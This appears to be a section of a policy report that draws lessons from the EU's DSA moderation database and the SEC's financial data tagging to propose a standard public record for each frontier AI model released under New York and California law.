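Even accurate reports are of little use for measuring a trend if they answer different questions each time. Regulators in other fields have dealt with this by giving companies a form with fixed fields and collecting the answers in one public place. The EU did this for social media platforms, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did it for company accounts. The EU data turned out to be much less comparable than you would expect from a fixed form.

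### Europe's database of moderation decisions

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a "statement of reasons". The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, and how to appeal. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls these statements the most developed existing record, with prescribed content, of individual decisions. Platforms also send them, without personal data, to a public Transparency Database, which the European Commission launched in September 2023.

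The database requires far more structure than SB 53 or the RAISE Act. According to the European Commission's *API and Schema*, a platform must choose one of 16 categories of violation, such as scams or self-harm, and at least one of eight types of content, including "other". It must also say whether the content was illegal or only broke the platform's terms, and describe the facts in up to 5,000 characters. Each entry gets a unique identifier and a permanent link.

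Having every platform's entries in one place makes very large studies possible. *Trading nuance for scale?* covers 439 million entries from eight platforms and finds that they enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically and uniformly across Europe. But the finding about automation depends on how the platforms filled in the automation field.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed all 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own periodic reports. X labelled 99.8% of the content it had moderated as "synthetic media", a category meant for content such as AI-generated images. It also reported that it made every decision on the day the content appeared, without any automation. Pinterest and LinkedIn put all their moderated content under "other".

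In their periodic reports, Facebook said that 94% of its removals of unpaid content were automatic and Instagram said 98%, but neither platform marked any of its database entries as a fully automated decision. Trujillo and colleagues note that the reports and the database agree only if one ignores the difference between full and partial automation, which the database was supposed to record.

An automated check for blank or invalid fields would have passed all these entries, because every answer was a permitted one. *Automated Transparency* (2024) likewise concludes that the database's structure leaves platforms a lot of discretion.

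### What common templates changed

Platforms' periodic reports under the EU's Digital Services Act used to differ in format and categories. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates and reporting periods and required platforms to publish the reports as CSV files, a simple spreadsheet format. The first harmonised reports were due by the end of February 2026, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025). A few days later, the Commission announced in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that people could now "easily compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms".

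That was too optimistic. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checks the same eight platforms' first harmonised reports against 630 million database entries from the second half of 2025. The table gives the number of actions each platform took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, as counted in the reports and in the database. The two counts should in principle match.

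| Platform | Database (millions) | Platform's report (millions) | Report divided by database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 0.93 |
| YouTube (ads) | 48.98 | 48.25 | 0.99 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 1.05 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 1.09 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 27 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 29 |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.17 | 29.95 | About 180 |
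| X | None | 20.87 | – |

In other cases, the database count is higher than the report's. Snapchat's database entries include about 1.76 million actions that followed notices of illegal content, but its report lists 2,961. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell from the data which count is right, or whether the platforms made mistakes or used different counting rules.

The templates did make the mismatches easier to find, because researchers could compare the files with a program instead of copying figures out by hand. But platforms also filled in some of the new fields wrongly. The templates had fields for the accuracy of automated moderation in each of the EU's 24 official languages, but Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube answered by country. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content. YouTube also put a link to a PDF in the field for its number of users.

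YouTube's accuracy figures are a good argument for requiring several measures. It reported that its automated moderation of user content was 98.9% accurate, but that its recall, the share of violations the system catches, was only 0.15%. A company free to report just one figure would surely choose the accuracy. Both figures can be true when violations are rare. If 10,000 of a million videos broke the rules and the system caught 15 of them without any false alarms, it would still be right about 99% of the videos.

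### Why company accounts are easier to compare

Since 2009, SEC rules have required companies to attach machine-readable tags to the figures in their financial statements, so that software can identify which number is revenue and which is debt. The SEC's *Financial Statement Data Sets* collect the tagged figures in a single format, as the companies filed them, so that users can compare them over time and between companies.

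A company can create a custom tag if the standard list has no suitable one, according to *U.S. GAAP* (2024), an SEC staff analysis of these tags. The SEC limits when companies may use custom tags and has acknowledged that they could make companies harder to compare. The share of custom tags fell from 18% in 2023 to 17% in 2024 (XBRL US, 2025). By comparison, YouTube put 94% of its content under "other" in the first 100 days of the European database.

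The accounts have mistakes too. In the SEC's *The Lessons of Structured Data*, a commissioner calls the tagging requirement a success but says some users have found material error rates in the tags.

Financial accounts probably work better than the platforms' reports mainly because accountants had agreed on what revenue and debt mean long before anyone had to tag them. Platforms had to report "partially" automated decisions without a shared understanding of what that meant. Frontier AI is somewhere in between, because a release date or a count of training operations can be defined in one sentence, but nobody has an agreed unit for a model's ability to hack. A common form should therefore define the simple facts first. For test scores, it should record how the company got them, without implying that different companies' scores are equivalent.

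A frontier AI database would also be tiny. Even if eight companies each released a model every month, it would gain only 96 records a year, and one official could read them all and call a company about any odd entry. Most objections about cost don't hold at this scale, since a one-page form adds little work for a company that already writes a 200-page system card.

### The EU's model reports

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers voluntarily show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model before putting it on the European market. The report must describe the model, justify the decision to release it, and document the risk assessment, including test methods, test results, and samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These reports are much closer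 to what a forecaster needs than the summaries SB 53 requires.

The public gets far less, because signatories have to publish a summary only if, and as far as, it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and the company may remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office could therefore end up with the best material for comparing developers, while outside forecasters still have to rely on system cards.

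The AI Act also requires developers to document the computing power they used in training and to give the AI Office that documentation on request. A company that sells its models in Europe therefore has to work out the figure already, and has little reason to object to the cost of also giving it to an American state.

### A minimum record for each model

The table below is a filled-in record for an invented model. It shows one test, and further tests would each need their own entries.

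| Field | Example | Do the state laws yield it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | EX-27-04, sold as Example Pro and Example Lite | No common identifier |
| Release date | First customer 3 March 2027, general release 10 May 2027 | Yes, but the company can choose which date to give |
| First internal use | 12 January 2027 | No |
| Training compute | Between 3 × 10^26 and 10^27 operations | No |
| Threshold | Hacking level 2, framework of 1 October 2026 | Yes, as text in the framework |
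| Finding | Cannot rule out | Partly, in a summary |
| Test and version | Network attacks 2.1, 40 exercises | No |
| Conditions | Safeguards off, can run code, 10 attempts per exercise | No |
| Score | 26 of 40 (previous model: 18 of 40) | No |
| Evaluator | Company staff; an outside laboratory reran 10 exercises | Partly, in a summary of third-party involvement |
| Redactions | Results of one other test withheld for public safety | Only if the company cut them from a required document |

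Companies already publish some of this voluntarily. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a researcher could fill in the release date, the finding on hacking, the outside evaluator and a Cyber Range score, but would probably have to leave training compute and the date of first internal use blank.

Each set of weights should have one identifier, with its product names listed under it. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would then be one entry.

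**First internal use** needs a careful definition, or companies will fill it in as inconsistently as platforms filled in the automation field. It could be defined as the first day any employee outside the teams that train and test the model used it for ordinary work. Companies often use early versions of a model while still training it, so the definition should count any version from the same training run.

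Publishing the date a model's internal use began, once the model is released, would let forecasters measure the delay between internal use and release, and correct their trends if the delay changes. A company might object that the date is a trade secret. That objection is fair before release but much weaker on release day, when the date no longer reveals a coming product. The record would still omit models that a company never releases. A state could require a record after, say, six months of internal use, but companies would then have a much stronger case for confidentiality.

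**Training compute** is commercially sensitive too, because competitors could use an exact figure to work out how efficient a company's methods are. Reporting a band would reveal less. Suppose each band covered roughly a factor of three, and a company's best model moved from the band of 1 to 3 × 10^26 operations to the band of 1 to 3 × 10^28 over three years. Its training compute would have grown by a factor of between 33 and 300, or about 3.2 to 6.7 times a year. That range is too wide to detect a small change in the growth rate, but it would show whether a better model came with much more compute. The band would also confirm that the model is over the legal threshold.

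**Scores** would be much more useful if companies published which exercises each model solved. In the example, the new model solved 26 exercises and the old one 18. If we treat these results as two separate samples, the true improvement could be anywhere from nothing to about 41 percentage points. But both models took the same test, so if the new model solved all 18 of the old model's exercises and eight more, the evidence of improvement is far stronger. If the models were equally good, each exercise that only one of them solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either, and the chance that the new model solved all eight would be 1 in 256.

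Companies could publish these results without revealing dangerous details by numbering the exercises instead of describing them. OpenAI already publishes its Cyber Range results scenario by scenario. Some results, especially in biology, may be hazardous in themselves. A company could withhold those, but the record should still show that it ran the test, so that readers don't assume it skipped the test.

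Companies could still choose tests that make their models look good. A simple safeguard would be to require each record to include every test from the previous one, even if the company has since adopted a better test. Suppose model A scores 40% and model B 70% on an old test, and on a new test B scores 30% and C 55%. Because B took both tests, a forecaster can see that each model beat the one before it, though not whether the second improvement was larger than the first. Without the overlap, C's 55% would look like a decline from B's 70%.

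This rule would still let companies add new tests, much as the SEC allows custom tags. Trujillo and colleagues similarly recommend that Europe's templates allow controlled extensions for cases that don't fit, along with clearer definitions and automatic checks before publication. The record requires much less information than the STREAM checklist, so it wouldn't be enough to judge whether a test was any good.

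### Who could require it?

New York's DIGIT is the only state office that might be able to require such a record without new legislation. The New York State Senate's text authorises DIGIT to adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act. Under that text, DIGIT also "may consider" additional reporting or publication requirements if it determines that they would facilitate safety and transparency.

Permission to consider a requirement seems to include permission to impose it, because an office doesn't need a law's permission to consider something, and the sentence granting that permission is in the section on rulemaking authority. A developer could argue otherwise, so DIGIT would face less legal risk if it began with a template for what the law already requires, such as release dates, findings and third-party involvement. Requirements to report training compute and first internal use would be new,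 and companies would be more likely to challenge them in court.

Any new rule from DIGIT should also include an exception for trade secrets and hazardous details, because the RAISE Act's redaction rule covers only frameworks and transparency reports and might not extend to a new kind of record.

One state's template would probably be enough, because anyone in the world could read the published records.

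California's Department of Technology has much less power. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, it can only recommend changes to the definitions of who and what the law covers, starting by 1 January 2027. It could well point out that outsiders can't verify a computing threshold while companies keep their computing use secret, but only the legislature could make them publish it.

Either legislature could amend its law to add the fields and set up a central archive. Giving a state office the power to maintain the template would be better than writing every field into the statute, because tests and training methods change faster than laws. The European Commission was able to change its database's categories in July 2025 to match the new report templates.

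Researchers could code the published reports themselves without waiting for any of this. Two people would fill in each record separately and then compare their answers. Anthropic and OpenAI together publish about two cards a month, so if each person spent two days on each card, a year of cards would take about 96 person-days, which one research group could manage.

Researchers couldn't fill in what companies don't publish, but marking those fields "not disclosed" would make the gaps easy to compare. That might put some pressure on companies to disclose more, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index did in 2024. Researchers could also start with the cards from 2026 and earlier, whereas a new state rule would probably cover only models released after it took effect.
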